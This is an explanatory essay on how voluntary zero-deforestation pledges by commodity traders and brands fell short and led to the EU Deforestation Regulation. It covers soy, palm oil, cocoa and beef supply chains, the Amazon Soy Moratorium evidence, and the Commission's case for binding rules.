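# From voluntary deforestation pledges to the EU Deforestation Regulation

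## Background: forest commodities, company pledges and EU lawmaking

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (2023), commonly called the Deforestation Regulation or EUDR, bars seven farm and forest commodities from the EU market if they come from land that lost its forest after 31 December 2020. The seven are cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soy and wood, and the law also covers many products made from them, such as beef, chocolate, tyres and furniture. Traders, food manufacturers and retailers had been making similar promises voluntarily for about seventeen years before the law. Since adopting it in 2023, the EU has twice postponed the date when companies must start to comply, which is now 30 December 2026 for large companies and 30 June 2027 for smaller ones, as Zantow notes in *How the EU Deforestation Policy Could Reduce Forest Loss Around the World* (2026).

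### How demand for farm goods clears forest

Deforestation is the conversion of forest to another land use, such as crops, pasture, mining or housing. Degradation leaves the forest in place but thinner or poorer, and it often precedes deforestation, according to the European Commission's impact assessment for the law, *Minimising the risk of deforestation and forest degradation* (2021). The world has lost about 489 million hectares to deforestation since 1990, an area larger than the European Union, and 88 percent of that loss was in the tropics. Annual deforestation fell from 17.6 million hectares in the 1990s to 10.9 million in 2015–2025. These figures come from the 2025 assessment by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), which Eco-Business summarises in *UN report*.

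In the preamble to its Deforestation Regulation, the European Union attributes almost 90 percent of global deforestation to agricultural expansion; the European Commission had earlier used a figure of around 80 percent. Singh and Persson's *Global patterns of commodity-driven deforestation and associated carbon emissions* gives the most detailed breakdown by commodity, tracing deforestation between 2001 and 2022 to 184 commodities in 179 countries. According to AlphaGalileo's press summary of the study, *The food commodities driving deforestation globally*, beef accounts for 40 percent of farm-driven deforestation, palm oil for 9 percent, soy for 5 percent, and cocoa, coffee and rubber together for 4 percent. Maize, rice and cassava together account for 11 percent, but Singh and Persson find that monitoring efforts have largely overlooked them.

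Estimates of the total area vary a good deal with the method. Our World in Data's *What has driven deforestation in the 21st century* cites the same study for an average of 5.6 million hectares a year lost to agriculture and plantations since 2000. That is roughly half of what the FAO's numbers would imply, so mixing hectares from the two counts is unwise.

When demand pushes up the price of beef or cocoa, a farmer at the forest edge can earn more from a cleared hectare than from a forested one. Where the state enforces land law weakly, clearing can also be a cheap way to claim land. The European Commission lists land speculation, along with cattle pasture and soy, among the top causes of deforestation in South America. In Southeast Asia the main crop driving deforestation is oil palm, and in Central and West Africa cocoa has had a large effect. Crops can also cause deforestation indirectly.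 For example, when soy growers buy old pasture, the ranchers who sold it may open new pasture deeper in the forest. Soy is both a direct and an indirect cause of deforestation in Brazil, Paraguay and Argentina, as zu Ermgassen, Bastos Lima and colleagues point out in *Addressing indirect sourcing in zero deforestation commodity supply chains* (2022).

A buyer at the far end of the supply chain usually learns none of this. Commodities are by definition interchangeable with other goods of the same type, and traders write their contracts accordingly. Zu Ermgassen and colleagues give the example of a soybean contract, which sets acceptable ranges for oil, moisture, foreign matter and damaged or green beans. Any load of the right grade meets the contract, whatever land it grew on. Beans from a century-old farm can therefore end up in the same silo, at the same price, as beans from land cleared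 last year.

The EU is a large buyer of such goods, though less dominant than it was. Between 1990 and 2008 it bought a third of the internationally traded farm products associated with deforestation, according to the European Union. By 2017 it accounted for 16 percent of the deforestation associated with international trade, behind China's 24 percent, according to WWF figures cited in Carbon Brief's *What does the EU’s new deforestation law mean for climate and biodiversity?* (2023). The latest estimate is from Trase, a research initiative that matches shipping and customs records to the places where crops grow. Trase's *EU’s deforestation footprint highlights need for EUDR* links EU imports to 112,500 hectares of clearing a year in 2021–2023, probably an underestimate, and puts the 2023 figure at less than half that of 2014. The 112,500 hectares are equal to about 2 percent of the 5.6 million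 hectares above.

Cocoa causes only 2 percent of farm-driven deforestation globally but about two fifths of the deforestation linked to EU imports, most of it from Côte d'Ivoire. Brazilian soy and beef and Indonesian palm oil come next. Zantow reports that the commodities covered by the law, excluding wood, account for 85 percent of the forest loss linked to EU imports, so the law's list fits what the EU buys better than it fits deforestation as a whole.

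### Why a few companies handle most of the trade

Hundreds of thousands of smallholders in Côte d'Ivoire grow 45 percent of the world's cocoa, but eight companies handled 60.6 percent of the country's cocoa exports in 2019. Exports of other commodities are similarly concentrated, according to data assembled by zu Ermgassen and colleagues. Four companies handled 64 percent of Indonesia's palm oil exports in 2018, and seven, including Cargill, Bunge and Archer Daniels Midland, handled 62.5 percent of soy exports from Brazil, Argentina and Paraguay. These firms are commodity traders, which buy crops in the producing country, often process them, and ship them to manufacturers abroad. Few firms dominate the business because it favors large companies and requires storage, processing plants, shipping and a good deal of credit.

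Manufacturers and retailers, further along the chain, own the brands that shoppers recognise, so a campaign against deforestation can hurt them most easily. Few of them buy directly from farms, so they depend on traders to carry out any promise they make about where their ingredients come from. This arrangement appeals to campaigners and governments because they can feasibly persuade a dozen traders and a few dozen brands, but not every farmer on a tropical frontier. In *Leveraging supply chains for climate action*, Mueller, Vasconcelos and Thomson (2025) found that seven companies accounted for 58 percent of the greenhouse gas emissions from deforestation and damaged peatland linked to exports of beef, soy, cocoa, palm oil and wood pulp from Brazil, Indonesia and Côte d'Ivoire.

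Traders, however, often know little about the farms their goods come from. Much of what they buy reaches them by indirect sourcing, through local middlemen instead of from the grower. In Côte d'Ivoire, village collectors sell cocoa to larger dealers, who sell it to exporters. Oil palm fruit spoils unless a mill processes it within 48 hours, so local agents gather it from many small plots and rush it to the nearest mill. A steer may be born on one ranch, raised on another and fattened on a third. Zu Ermgassen and colleagues estimate that indirect sourcing accounts for 12 to 42 percent of major traders' purchases for soy, 15 to 90 percent for palm oil, 94 to 99 percent for live cattle exports from Brazil and 100 percent for cocoa. Traders use middlemen because one contract with an aggregator costs far less than hundreds with individual farmers.

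Exporters also have no control over goods sold within the producing country. Brazilians eat most of the beef that Brazil produces, and beef is the largest cause of forest clearing.

### The company pledges

A zero-deforestation pledge is a company's or industry's voluntary promise not to produce or buy goods from recently cleared forest land. It needs a cut-off date to define "recently" and rules out only goods from land cleared after that date. It also has to specify which crops and regions it covers, whether it binds only direct suppliers or also the suppliers of middlemen, and who checks compliance. Some pledges promise zero *net* deforestation, which protects old forest much less because new planting in one place can offset clearing in another.

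The first big company pledge was the Amazon Soy Moratorium. In July 2006, after a Greenpeace campaign traced Amazon soy to European chicken feed, Brazil's main soy traders agreed not to buy soybeans grown on Amazon land cleared after that month. The parties later moved the cut-off to 2008, and the agreement lasted until a recent suspension that Trase describes as a threat to years of progress. In 2009, also under pressure from campaigners, Brazil's largest meat-packers promised to remove deforestation from their supply chains in the Amazon.

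In 2010 the Consumer Goods Forum, an association of several hundred large manufacturers and retailers, promised to help achieve zero net deforestation by 2020, focusing mainly on beef, soy, palm oil and paper. Wilmar, the largest palm oil trader, announced a policy of "no deforestation, no peat, no exploitation" in December 2013 and extended it to the independent mills and growers that supplied it. Several rivals adopted similar policies over the following year. In September 2014 dozens of governments, many large companies, and civil society and indigenous groups endorsed the New York Declaration on Forests. Its non-binding goals were to halve the loss of natural forest by 2020, end it by 2030, and have companies remove deforestation from palm oil, soy, paper and beef by 2020.

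The soy and palm oil traders adopted purchasing rules, which a single shipment could break and an outsider with satellite images could in principle check. The Consumer Goods Forum and the signatories of the New York Declaration instead set a distant goal, for 2020, and nobody could say for certain before then that a given company had failed. The signatories missed the goal, though some of the purchasing rules did better. The European Union chose 31 December 2020 as the law's cut-off date partly to match the New York Declaration.

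### How an EU regulation comes into being

The EU legislates mainly through directives and regulations. A directive sets an aim, and each of the 27 member states writes its own national law to meet it. A regulation binds companies and governments directly, with the same wording in every member state.

Three institutions take part in making an EU law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the proposal, and with few exceptions no other body can. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, each amend the text and must then agree on a single version. In the Council, a law of this kind needs the votes of at least 55 percent of member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population, so one unwilling government cannot block it. Parliament may ask the Commission for a proposal, and in October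 2020 it requested rules on deforestation "based on mandatory due diligence".

The Commission published its proposal on 17 November 2021. The Council fixed its negotiating position on 28 June 2022, and Parliament did so on 13 September. Negotiators for the two institutions then met with the Commission in closed sessions, called trilogues, and reached an informal deal on 5 December. Parliament formally approved the text on 19 April 2023 by 552 votes to 44, with 43 abstentions, as Carbon Brief reported, and the Council followed on 16 May. The presidents of both institutions signed the law on 31 May.

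The Deforestation Regulation became binding EU law when it entered into force on 29 June 2023, the twentieth day after its publication in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission then had to start on its own tasks, such as building the database for companies' declarations. Companies must obey the main rules only from the date of application, which was originally 30 December 2024, or six months later for most micro and small businesses. According to the preamble, companies and authorities needed a reasonable period to prepare. Because the date of application is part of the legal text, Parliament and the Council can move it only by passing an amending law, as they did for both postponements.

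### What the law demands

The EU Deforestation Regulation sets three conditions for any covered product that a company sells in the EU or exports from it. First, the product must be deforestation-free, meaning that its raw material comes from land that was not converted from forest to farmland after 31 December 2020. For wood, the harvest must also have caused no forest degradation after that date. Second, the product must have been produced in compliance with the relevant laws of the country of production, including those on land use, labour and human rights. Third, it must be covered by a due diligence statement. The operator, the company or person that first places the product on the EU market or exports it, is chiefly responsible for filing this statement. Due diligence means collecting information on the product's origin, including the geolocation (coordinates) of the plots where the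 commodity was produced, assessing the risk that the product breaks the rules, and reducing that risk until it is negligible. The amount of checking required depends partly on country benchmarking, the Commission's classification of producing countries as low, standard or high risk. The rules apply to goods produced inside the EU as well as to imports. They replace the 2010 Timber Regulation, which covered only illegally logged wood, and exclude products from forest converted to farmland after the cutoff date even if the conversion was legal where it happened.

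### Milestones, 2006 to 2023

| Date | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| July 2006 | Soy traders in Brazil agree the Amazon Soy Moratorium | Voluntary |
| 2009 | Large Brazilian meat-packers promise zero deforestation in the Amazon | Voluntary |
| October 2010 | The EU adopts the Timber Regulation against illegally logged wood | Binding |
| November 2010 | The Consumer Goods Forum promises to help achieve zero net deforestation by 2020 | Voluntary |
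| December 2013 | Wilmar announces its palm oil policy; rivals follow | Voluntary |
| September 2014 | Governments, companies and civil society groups endorse the New York Declaration on Forests | Voluntary |
| July 2019 | The Commission says it will assess new measures, including legislation | Policy statement |
| October 2020 | Parliament asks the Commission for a law | Formal request |
| November 2021 | The Commission proposes the Deforestation Regulation | Draft law |
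| December 2022 | Parliament and Council negotiators agree on a text | Informal deal |
| April–May 2023 | Parliament and the Council approve and sign the law | Adopted |
| 29 June 2023 | The Deforestation Regulation enters into force | Binding; main company duties start later |

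## What the company pledges achieved and where they fell short

A zero-deforestation pledge protects forest only if a company signs it, sets a scope and a deadline, traces its goods back to the land they came from, checks that land for recent clearing, and stops buying from offenders. Missing any of these five steps makes the earlier ones much less effective. For example, a trader that maps every farm but never stops buying from any of them gives growers little reason to change. Companies fell short at all five steps. The Amazon Soy Moratorium did best, largely because the Brazilian state helped and nearly every buyer took part.

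### Signing

The Forest 500, a yearly assessment by the research non-profit Global Canopy, is the fullest record of who has signed pledges. It covers the 350 companies most exposed to palm oil, soy, beef, leather, timber, and pulp and paper, plus the 150 financial institutions that provide them with the most money, according to Global Canopy's *Financial institutions woefully behind on deforestation risk*. Assessors score the strength of each company's policies, how it carries them out and whether it reports progress. They rely on what the company publishes, so a high score does not prove that forests are still standing. The assessment also omits cocoa, coffee and rubber, which the EU law covers.

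In January 2021, weeks after many companies' own deadlines had passed, 43 percent of the 350 companies and 150 banks and investors in the Forest 500 had no deforestation commitment, according to Global Canopy's *43% of the Forest 500 companies and financial institutions* (2021). The banks and investors raised the overall figure, as 95 of them had no policy, according to Global Canopy's *Nearly 100 financial institutions risk funding deforestation with $2.7 trillion* (2021), compared with about a third of the companies. But a company counted as committed even if it had a policy for palm oil and none for beef. Only 25 percent of the companies had a commitment for every high-risk commodity they handled, according to Global Canopy's *Time for change*.

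Little changed over the next two years. Hood (2022), in *Global firms fall short on forest protection vows*, reported that one company in three still had no commitment in January 2022. In February 2023, 40 percent of the 500 had no policy at all, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Report finds that 40% of the companies and financial institutions* (2023), and the share of companies covering all their commodities had reached 29 percent. Mongabay's *Corporate giants fall short on forest protection commitments* (2025) lists 24 companies that made no commitment in a decade of assessments.

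Market share matters more than the number of signatures, because a farmer whom one trader turns away can sell to another. According to estimates compiled in *Criteria for effective zero-deforestation commitments* (Garrett, Levy and colleagues, 2019), companies with some kind of deforestation policy handled 65 percent of the world's palm oil in 2017, but only 11 percent of its soy and 11 percent of its beef, the largest cause of farm-driven deforestation. Even these shares probably overstate coverage, since they include companies with weak policies.

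### Setting a scope and a deadline

Garrett and colleagues used workshops and a literature review to draw up eleven criteria for an effective pledge, then applied them to the 52 commitments that Global Canopy had found among 250 companies in 2016. The criteria are predictions about what should work, and the group did not measure forest loss under each pledge.

Of the 52 commitments, 44 percent promised only zero *net* deforestation. Deadlines were often years away. Of the six pledges specific to palm oil, three aimed for 2020 and one gave no date. A distant deadline can even do harm by giving landowners who expect a ban a reason to clear forest before it takes effect.

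Most of the pledges also covered far more land than anyone was checking. Of the general pledges (those not limited to one commodity), 91 percent applied worldwide, but only the Brazilian Amazon had a working system for enforcing a pledge across a whole region. *Using supply chain data to monitor zero deforestation commitments* (zu Ermgassen, Ayre and colleagues, 2020) found the same mismatch in the soy trade by comparing the wording of each pledge with what the company had disclosed about enforcing it.

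| Soy pledge | Year | Area | Cut-off or target date | Enforcement disclosed by about 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soy Moratorium | 2006 | Brazilian Amazon | July 2008 | Independent audits using satellite images |
| Cargill | 2014 | Global | 2030 | Efforts focused on illegal clearing |
| Bunge | 2015 | Global | 2020–2025 | Flagged 98 farms in 2017/18 and suspended nine |
| Archer Daniels Midland | 2015 | Global | None | Talks with suppliers; no figures on breaches |
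| Amaggi | 2017 | Global | None | Flagged 1,315 supplier registrations in 2018; did not report what it did next |
| Louis Dreyfus | 2018 | Global | None | No details |
| Glencore | 2019 | Global | None | Found breaches; gave no number and no response |

Zu Ermgassen and colleagues point out that without a cut-off date, growers still get the message that they can sell soy from newly cleared land without consequences.

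Some pledges also left unclear what counted as "forest". Most clearing for Brazilian soy now happens in the Cerrado, a savannah region south and east of the Amazon where tall woodland alternates with scrub and grass. Cargill, Amaggi and Louis Dreyfus named the Cerrado in their commitments, but other traders did not make clear which of its vegetation they meant to protect.

### Tracing, checking and dropping suppliers

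Few companies knew where their goods came from. CDP, a non-profit that collects companies' environmental disclosures, found in its 2021 data that only 23 percent of the companies that agreed to report could trace more than 90 percent of their volume of at least one commodity to a municipality. A municipality can contain hundreds of farms, so even these companies could not necessarily tell whether a particular supplier had cleared land. In beef, the two specific pledges that Garrett and colleagues examined covered only the ranches that sell directly to the slaughterhouse, leaving out the ranches where the calves are born.

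Most companies relied on certification to check the land, with an auditor inspecting a farm or plantation against a published standard. About 88 percent of the commitments in Garrett and colleagues' sample worked this way. But joining is voluntary, so growers who cleared their land long ago and have nothing to change tend to join first. Certified supply is also far smaller than the volume under pledge. All six palm oil pledges relied on the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, whose standard covered about 20 percent of the world's oil palm area, and the equivalent scheme for soy covered less than 2 percent of the market.

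Almost a third of companies with at least one commitment were not monitoring their own suppliers, and 47 percent did not publish the volumes they used, according to Grist's *The majority of the world promised to end deforestation*. In the 2023 Forest 500, only half of the 100 companies that had pledged on all their commodities were actively monitoring. About 50 of the 350 most exposed companies therefore had both a complete pledge and a way to know whether they were keeping it.

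Traders lose business when they drop offending farms, and there is less evidence for this step than for any other. Only 3 percent of the general pledges mentioned a system for excluding offending farms from the market. Bunge's figures in the table, among the few that any trader has published, show that it suspended roughly one in eleven flagged farms. Some of the others may have had a good explanation, but Bunge's disclosure does not show whether they did.

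A company could also keep its pledge in one part of its business and buy freely in another. In 2009 Amaggi and Louis Dreyfus set up a joint venture, ALZ Grãos, in Matopiba, the part of the Cerrado where soy is expanding fastest into native vegetation. The parents' own purchases appear to be linked to fairly little deforestation, but when zu Ermgassen and colleagues added the joint venture's purchases, the deforestation linked to Amaggi's soy in 2017 rose fivefold and that linked to Louis Dreyfus's rose tenfold. ALZ sells only to Asia, while its parents supply the more demanding European buyers, according to an analysis published by Evidensia. Trase data used in the same analysis show that Brazilian soy bound for Denmark in 2020 was linked to 79 hectares of deforestation per 100,000 tonnes, compared with 445 for soy bound for China.

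### The missed 2020 targets

The Consumer Goods Forum and the signatories of the New York Declaration on Forests missed their 2020 goals on both overall forest loss and deforestation in commodity supply chains.

The commodity goal is the easiest to judge. When its deadline passed, three quarters of the companies in the Forest 500 had no deforestation policy for at least one of their commodities, so they could not credibly claim to have eliminated deforestation from those supply chains. Of the companies with some commitment, 34 percent had not reported any progress in the previous two years.

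Progress on forest loss itself was also far too slow. By the FAO's count, annual deforestation fell by 38 percent between the 1990s and the decade from 2015 to 2025. The signatories of the New York Declaration had wanted to halve the loss of natural forest in six years. (The FAO measures something slightly different, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.)

The Declaration did not make any single company responsible for meeting its commodity goal. Signatories undertook to do their part according to their "varying mandates, capabilities, and circumstances", and to "support and help meet" a goal for the private sector as a whole. Cargill signed the Declaration and the same year announced its own target of halving deforestation in its supply chains by 2020 and ending it by 2030, ten years later than the goal it had endorsed.

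In 2021, at the COP26 climate summit in Glasgow, more than 100 governments promised to halt and reverse deforestation by 2030.

### Measured effects in soy and palm oil

A company can miss its deadline and still do some good, so it is more useful to compare what happened with and without a pledge. This comparison is difficult because buyers mix crops from many farms and traders do not publish their contracts.

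Zu Ermgassen and colleagues traced Brazilian soy exports from 2006 to 2017. They used shipping records, tax and ownership registers and silo locations to link each cargo to the municipality where the beans probably grew. They then overlaid maps of soy fields on maps of forest loss and counted soy planted on land cleared within the previous five years. They assigned each trader a share of that clearing in proportion to its share of the municipality's soy.

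The share of Cerrado soy exports handled by companies with pledges rose from zero in 2013 to 46.5 percent in 2017, but these companies' exposure to deforestation there did not improve. Bunge's exposure stayed near or above the market average, and Cargill's fluctuated around it with no clear trend. The location of a trader's silos and crushing plants predicted its exposure better than its pledges did.

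This evidence covers only two or three years after the main company pledges, which date from 2014 and 2015. The method also cannot detect a trader that buys only from deforestation-free farms within a municipality where deforestation is high. Zu Ermgassen and colleagues reply that such selective buying would achieve little, since the rejected farms could sell to another trader. I expect this to hold wherever many buyers have made no pledge, as was the case in the Cerrado.

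Pledges had much wider coverage in palm oil. The University of Geneva's *Zero-deforestation commitments* (2026) found that companies in Indonesia largely kept their promises and that clearing fell in the areas their commitments covered, but it fell at nearly the same pace elsewhere. The study attributes the decline to broader causes, including regulation, weaker economic incentives to clear, and earlier clearing that had used up much of the accessible forest. The comparison would understate the pledges' effect if growers outside them also held back because they hoped to sell to the big traders one day.

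### The Amazon Soy Moratorium

The Soy Moratorium is the best evidence that a voluntary promise can save forest. The share of new soy fields in the Amazon that replaced forest fell from about 30 percent before the Moratorium to about 1 percent afterwards, even as the soy area more than doubled, according to Mongabay's *Brazil's soy moratorium dramatically reduced Amazon deforestation* (2015). Those figures alone do not show that the Moratorium caused the drop, because Brazil's government was cracking down on illegal clearing in the same years.

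Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*, separated the two with a method called triple differences. The Moratorium applied only to the Amazon, only after 2006 and only to soy, so its effect should appear where all three conditions meet. They sampled points two kilometres apart and compared the change in the deforestation rate after 2006 on both sides of the boundary between the Amazon and the Cerrado:

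*effect = (change in Amazon − change in Cerrado) on land suited to soy − (change in Amazon − change in Cerrado) on land unsuited to soy*

On land suited to soy, the Amazon's annual deforestation rate fell by 0.70 percentage points more than the Cerrado's. Comparing the two regions removes the effect of anything that changed soy land everywhere, such as a fall in crop prices. On unsuitable land, the difference was 0.13 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Subtracting it from the first difference removes the effect of anything that changed the whole Amazon, such as tougher policing. In the full model, which controls for other influences, the Moratorium's estimated effect is a reduction of 0.66 points a year, or 18,000 square kilometres of forest saved between 2006 and 2016, with a margin of error of 9,000 either way.

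The Amazon Soy Moratorium avoided about 18,000 square kilometres of deforestation over ten years. That was about a quarter of the decline on soy-suitable land, but a much smaller part of the decline in the Amazon as a whole. It averages 1,800 square kilometres a year, or roughly 8 percent of the fall in annual Amazon deforestation between 2004 and 2012. Dan Nepstad, who led an earlier study of the subject, guessed 5 to 10 percent in Mongabay's *Amazon Soy Moratorium* (2017), which is probably consistent with this figure.

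Several conditions made this result possible, and few other pledges have had them. The signatories bought about 90 percent of the soy grown in the Amazon, so a farmer who cleared forest had almost nowhere else to sell. Farmers also had plenty of old pasture they could plant instead of clearing forest. The law already limited clearing, too. Landowners in the Amazon may clear only 20 percent of their property, whereas in the Cerrado they may clear 65 to 80 percent. A similar pledge in the Cerrado would therefore require farmers to give up far more land that they may legally clear.

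The Brazilian state also supplied the tools for checking compliance with the soy moratorium. Each year a working group of traders, campaigners and government agencies compares maps of soy fields with the government's satellite record of deforestation. The group uses a public register of rural properties to identify the farms responsible, and traders must consult the resulting list before they buy. Rausch reports in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium* that monitoring covered 98 percent of the soy area in the 2018/19 season.

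Heilmayr and colleagues could test how much monitoring and registration mattered because the two reached different places at different times. Where a property was neither monitored nor registered, the Moratorium had no detectable effect. With one of the two, deforestation fell by about 1.1 percentage points a year, and with both it fell by 1.5. Registration without the Moratorium also had no measurable effect. Farmers who planned to sell to the big traders may have registered sooner, which would exaggerate the pattern somewhat, but the reductions are hard to credit to companies acting alone.

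Some of the clearing may have moved elsewhere. Heilmayr and colleagues found no sign of this in the nearby Cerrado or on the soy farms, but their method cannot detect shifts to more distant regions, so they make no claim about deforestation worldwide.

### Monitoring and tracing capacity

Defenders of the pledges argue, with some justification, that even incomplete ones built skills and systems that had not existed before. By 2019 Bunge reported that it could trace to the farm 90 percent of its direct purchases in Matopiba and Mato Grosso, the largest soy state. Archer Daniels Midland had collected the boundaries of every supplier farm in 13 priority municipalities. Disclosure has also grown, with a record 1,583 companies reporting through CDP in 2025 on how they manage deforestation, according to the Accountability Framework initiative's *New insights from the AFi and CDP show company progress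 on deforestation* (2026).

Seven companies with pledges in the Cerrado handled 66 percent of its soy, but none appears to have fully carried out its pledge. According to a study summarised by TABLE, full implementation could have cut clearing for soy there by 46 percent between 2006 and 2015, which suggests that the pledges were sound but poorly implemented.

Companies had the farm maps but mostly kept buying. Zu Ermgassen and colleagues write that transparency is necessary to hold a company to account but does not reduce deforestation by itself. The ability to trace goods was also patchy, concentrated among direct suppliers and a few large traders. CDP's tracing figures suggest that most companies were still far from able to prove where their goods came from when the EU, citing the weak record of voluntary action, turned to a binding law.

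## Why the EU chose binding rules over more voluntary measures

Until 2023, the EU's binding rules on deforestation covered little besides illegally logged wood and crops grown for biofuel. For beef, soy, cocoa and palm oil sold as food, the EU relied on company pledges, private certification and cooperation with producing countries. The Commission built its case for a law between 2018 and 2021, and Parliament and the national governments then took eighteen months to agree on the text.

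### From policy paper to proposal

The Commission's environment department published a roadmap in 2018. *Stepping up EU Action to Protect and Restore the World’s Forests* (European Commission, 2019), the policy paper that followed on 23 July 2019, came with a list of more than thirty actions but did not commit anyone to a law. In a summary of the paper, the European Commission (2019) spoke only of "exploring possible legislative measures". That December, ministers from the member states endorsed the plan and agreed that existing policies would not halt deforestation. The new Commission under Ursula von der Leyen, which had just taken office, confirmed the plan in the European Green Deal, its programme for climate and the environment.

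On 22 October 2020 the European Parliament voted by 377 to 75, with 243 abstentions, to ask for a law. According to its official summary, *An EU legal framework to halt and reverse EU-driven global deforestation* (2020), members wanted mandatory due diligence for companies of every size, liability for the damage those companies caused, and protection for savannahs, wetlands and peatlands as well as forests. Members found that certification schemes had helped business and civil society understand the problem but had not kept harmful goods off the EU market.

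The centre-right European People's Party, the largest group, accounted for 145 of the abstentions and the far-right Identity and Democracy for 60, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *An EU legal framework to halt and reverse EU-driven global deforestation*. Many of the abstainers probably disliked this text more than the idea of a law, since 552 members voted for the finished regulation in 2023. The resolution did not start the process, because the Commission had already put a legislative proposal on its agenda when Parliament began work on its recommendations, according to Berning and Sotirov's *Hardening corporate accountability in commodity supply chains* (2023).

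The Commission's public consultation ran from September to December 2020 and drew 1,194,761 responses, the second-highest number in EU history. According to the annexes to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report minimising the risk of deforestation and forest degradation* (2021), all but 1,150 came from a campaign in which a group of NGOs supplied a form with the answers already filled in. When it presented its proposal, the European Commission (2021) cited "more than 1.2 million" responses as a sign of overwhelming support from citizens. The total shows that campaigners could mobilise many people, but it is weak evidence of what the public thought about any particular measure.

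Commission staff analysed the other 1,150 responses separately. Of these, 81 percent expected EU action to reduce global deforestation "much" or "very much", and 88 percent wanted an EU definition of deforestation-free goods instead of a test of legality alone. These respondents chose to take part, so they are not a representative sample of the public either.

The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks impact assessments before the Commission proposes a law, rejected the first version of the deforestation assessment in May 2021. It objected that the draft made too little use of the lessons of the Timber Regulation, did not explain how staff had selected the options, and left unclear how much the law could reduce deforestation worldwide. The Board passed a revised version in July, but the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) was only "positive with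 reservations". The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) followed on 17 November.

### Four failures of markets and rules

In the impact assessment, the European Commission set out four reasons why the problem would not solve itself.

Buyers of soy from newly cleared land do not pay for the carbon released, the species lost or the rain that no longer falls on neighbouring farms. Economists call such harms externalities, and governments can tax or regulate the activities that cause them.

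Careful companies are also at a disadvantage because they compete with firms that spend nothing on clean sourcing. As evidence, the Commission cited the finding that 43 percent of the companies and financial institutions in the Forest 500 had no deforestation commitment. Financial institutions do not import soy, but a third of the companies had no commitment either, so careful importers still had many rivals that had promised nothing.

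The third failure was a gap in the law. No EU law dealt generally with deforestation caused by farming, and governments had discussed a binding forest treaty since the 1992 Rio summit without agreeing on one. France and Germany had begun writing their own supply-chain laws, so companies might have to follow different rules in different member states. The EU had also tried bilateral agreements, under which a timber-exporting country licenses legal wood for the EU market. More than 15 years after that programme began, Indonesia was the only one of the 15 countries involved that had a working licensing system, and the scheme covered 3 percent of EU timber imports.

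Finally, buyers lack reliable information about where goods come from. The Commission gave this failure only two sentences, although it makes the others harder to fix. Shoppers willing to pay more for deforestation-free chocolate cannot do so if they cannot identify it.

A tax could in principle correct the prices, and a label or disclosure rule could supply some of the information. The case for compulsory sourcing rules therefore depended mostly on fair competition, because unless a rule binds every seller, those who ignore it can undercut those who follow it.

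### How a careful importer loses business

Suppose two importers each bring 10,000 tonnes of soy into the EU every year. Both pay €400 a tonne and can sell at €420. The careful importer spends another €12 a tonne on mapping farms, keeping its soy apart from other loads and avoiding suppliers that clear forest. Its rival spends nothing on this. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Situation | Careful importer | Rival |
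|---|---|---|
| No law, both sell at €420 | €80,000 profit | €200,000 profit |
| No law, rival cuts the price to €410 and the careful importer matches it | €20,000 loss | €100,000 profit |
| A law makes both spend €12 a tonne, both sell at €420 | €80,000 profit | €80,000 profit |

Without a law, the rival can undercut the careful importer and take its customers. The careful importer must then sell at a loss, find buyers who will pay extra, or quietly stop checking. With a law, neither can sell at €410 without losing money. Importers still have to pay the €12 for checks, and will probably pass some of it on to feed makers and shoppers, but they can no longer win business by refusing to pay it.

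A company that has already done the work can even earn more than its rival under the law. If the careful importer has finished mapping its farms and now spends only €5 a tonne, while its rival starts from nothing and spends €12, their profits under the law are €150,000 and €80,000. Companies that took their pledges seriously could therefore have a commercial reason to want a law, as well as a complaint about fairness.

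This assumes that the authorities enforce the law. The rival would save €120,000 a year by faking its paperwork. If inspectors catch one cheat in twenty, the fine has to exceed €2.4 million to make cheating unprofitable on average. The law also puts competitors on equal terms only within the EU, since an importer elsewhere can still buy at €400.

Many companies agreed with the basic argument. The Commission asked whether EU measures would reduce unfair competition from businesses that had made no voluntary pledges. About 51 percent of the responding businesses and industry associations said yes, 34 percent said maybe, and 9 percent said no. Calling the competition "unfair" encouraged a yes, and a company could say yes and still oppose the law that followed. But respondents also named the higher price of deforestation-free products as the biggest obstacle to clean supply chains, as the example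 assumes.

### Why the voluntary options dropped out

The Commission began with 17 possible measures and graded each on feasibility, effectiveness, cost, likely difficulties and feedback. It discarded 11, including information campaigns, "green diplomacy", broad trade agreements and a scheme modelled on the Kimberley Process for conflict diamonds. It also rejected extending the Timber Regulation to farm goods if the only test was still whether they were produced legally. Under such a rule, a country could keep its access to the EU market by loosening its own forest laws.

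Voluntary due diligence, labelling and private certification were the options closest to what companies were already doing. The Commission concluded that companies and others had tried such measures for years "with little success".

Under voluntary due diligence, an industry group or the Commission would have written a common procedure, and companies that followed it would have appeared on a public register. The Commission expected free-riding, with firms outside the scheme avoiding the costs that members paid. Expelling a member would have little effect if the company could go on trading as before. As more companies joined, membership would also do less to set them apart from competitors, leaving them less reason to follow the procedure fully. About 57 percent of respondents in the consultation rated this option unsuitable.

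A voluntary label, similar to the EU's organic logo, would have depended on companies applying for it and shoppers choosing it. Labels do sometimes work. The Commission cited US experiments in which sales of two popular coffees rose by almost 10 percent when they carried a Fair Trade label. But there are so many labels that shoppers tire of them, and Parliament objected that relying on labels shifts responsibility from companies to consumers. A label is also much less useful for soy, which most shoppers buy only indirectly, in meat and eggs from chickens fed on it.

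Private certification was already widespread, and many businesses wanted the EU to accept certificates as proof of compliance. The Commission pointed to weak auditing and gaps in the systems for tracing certified goods along the supply chain. For example, a dishonest company can sell more "certified" timber than it buys, and an auditor who follows every procedure may still miss it. Certification also costs small producers proportionately more than large ones.

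The evidence behind "little success" was weaker than the phrase suggests. The Commission relied partly on the Forest 500 figure and partly on a review of more than 150 voluntary schemes. Over 80 percent of the schemes performed poorly on at least one indicator, but that is an easy test to fail. The Commission's own annexes describe the results on whether voluntary commitments had reduced deforestation as inconclusive. The Soy Moratorium had clearly worked, but hardly any competitors remained outside it to undercut its members.

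Commission staff added a summary table of the screening after the Scrutiny Board complained that it could not tell how they had chosen the options. The published version is therefore probably in part a justification of a choice the staff had already made.

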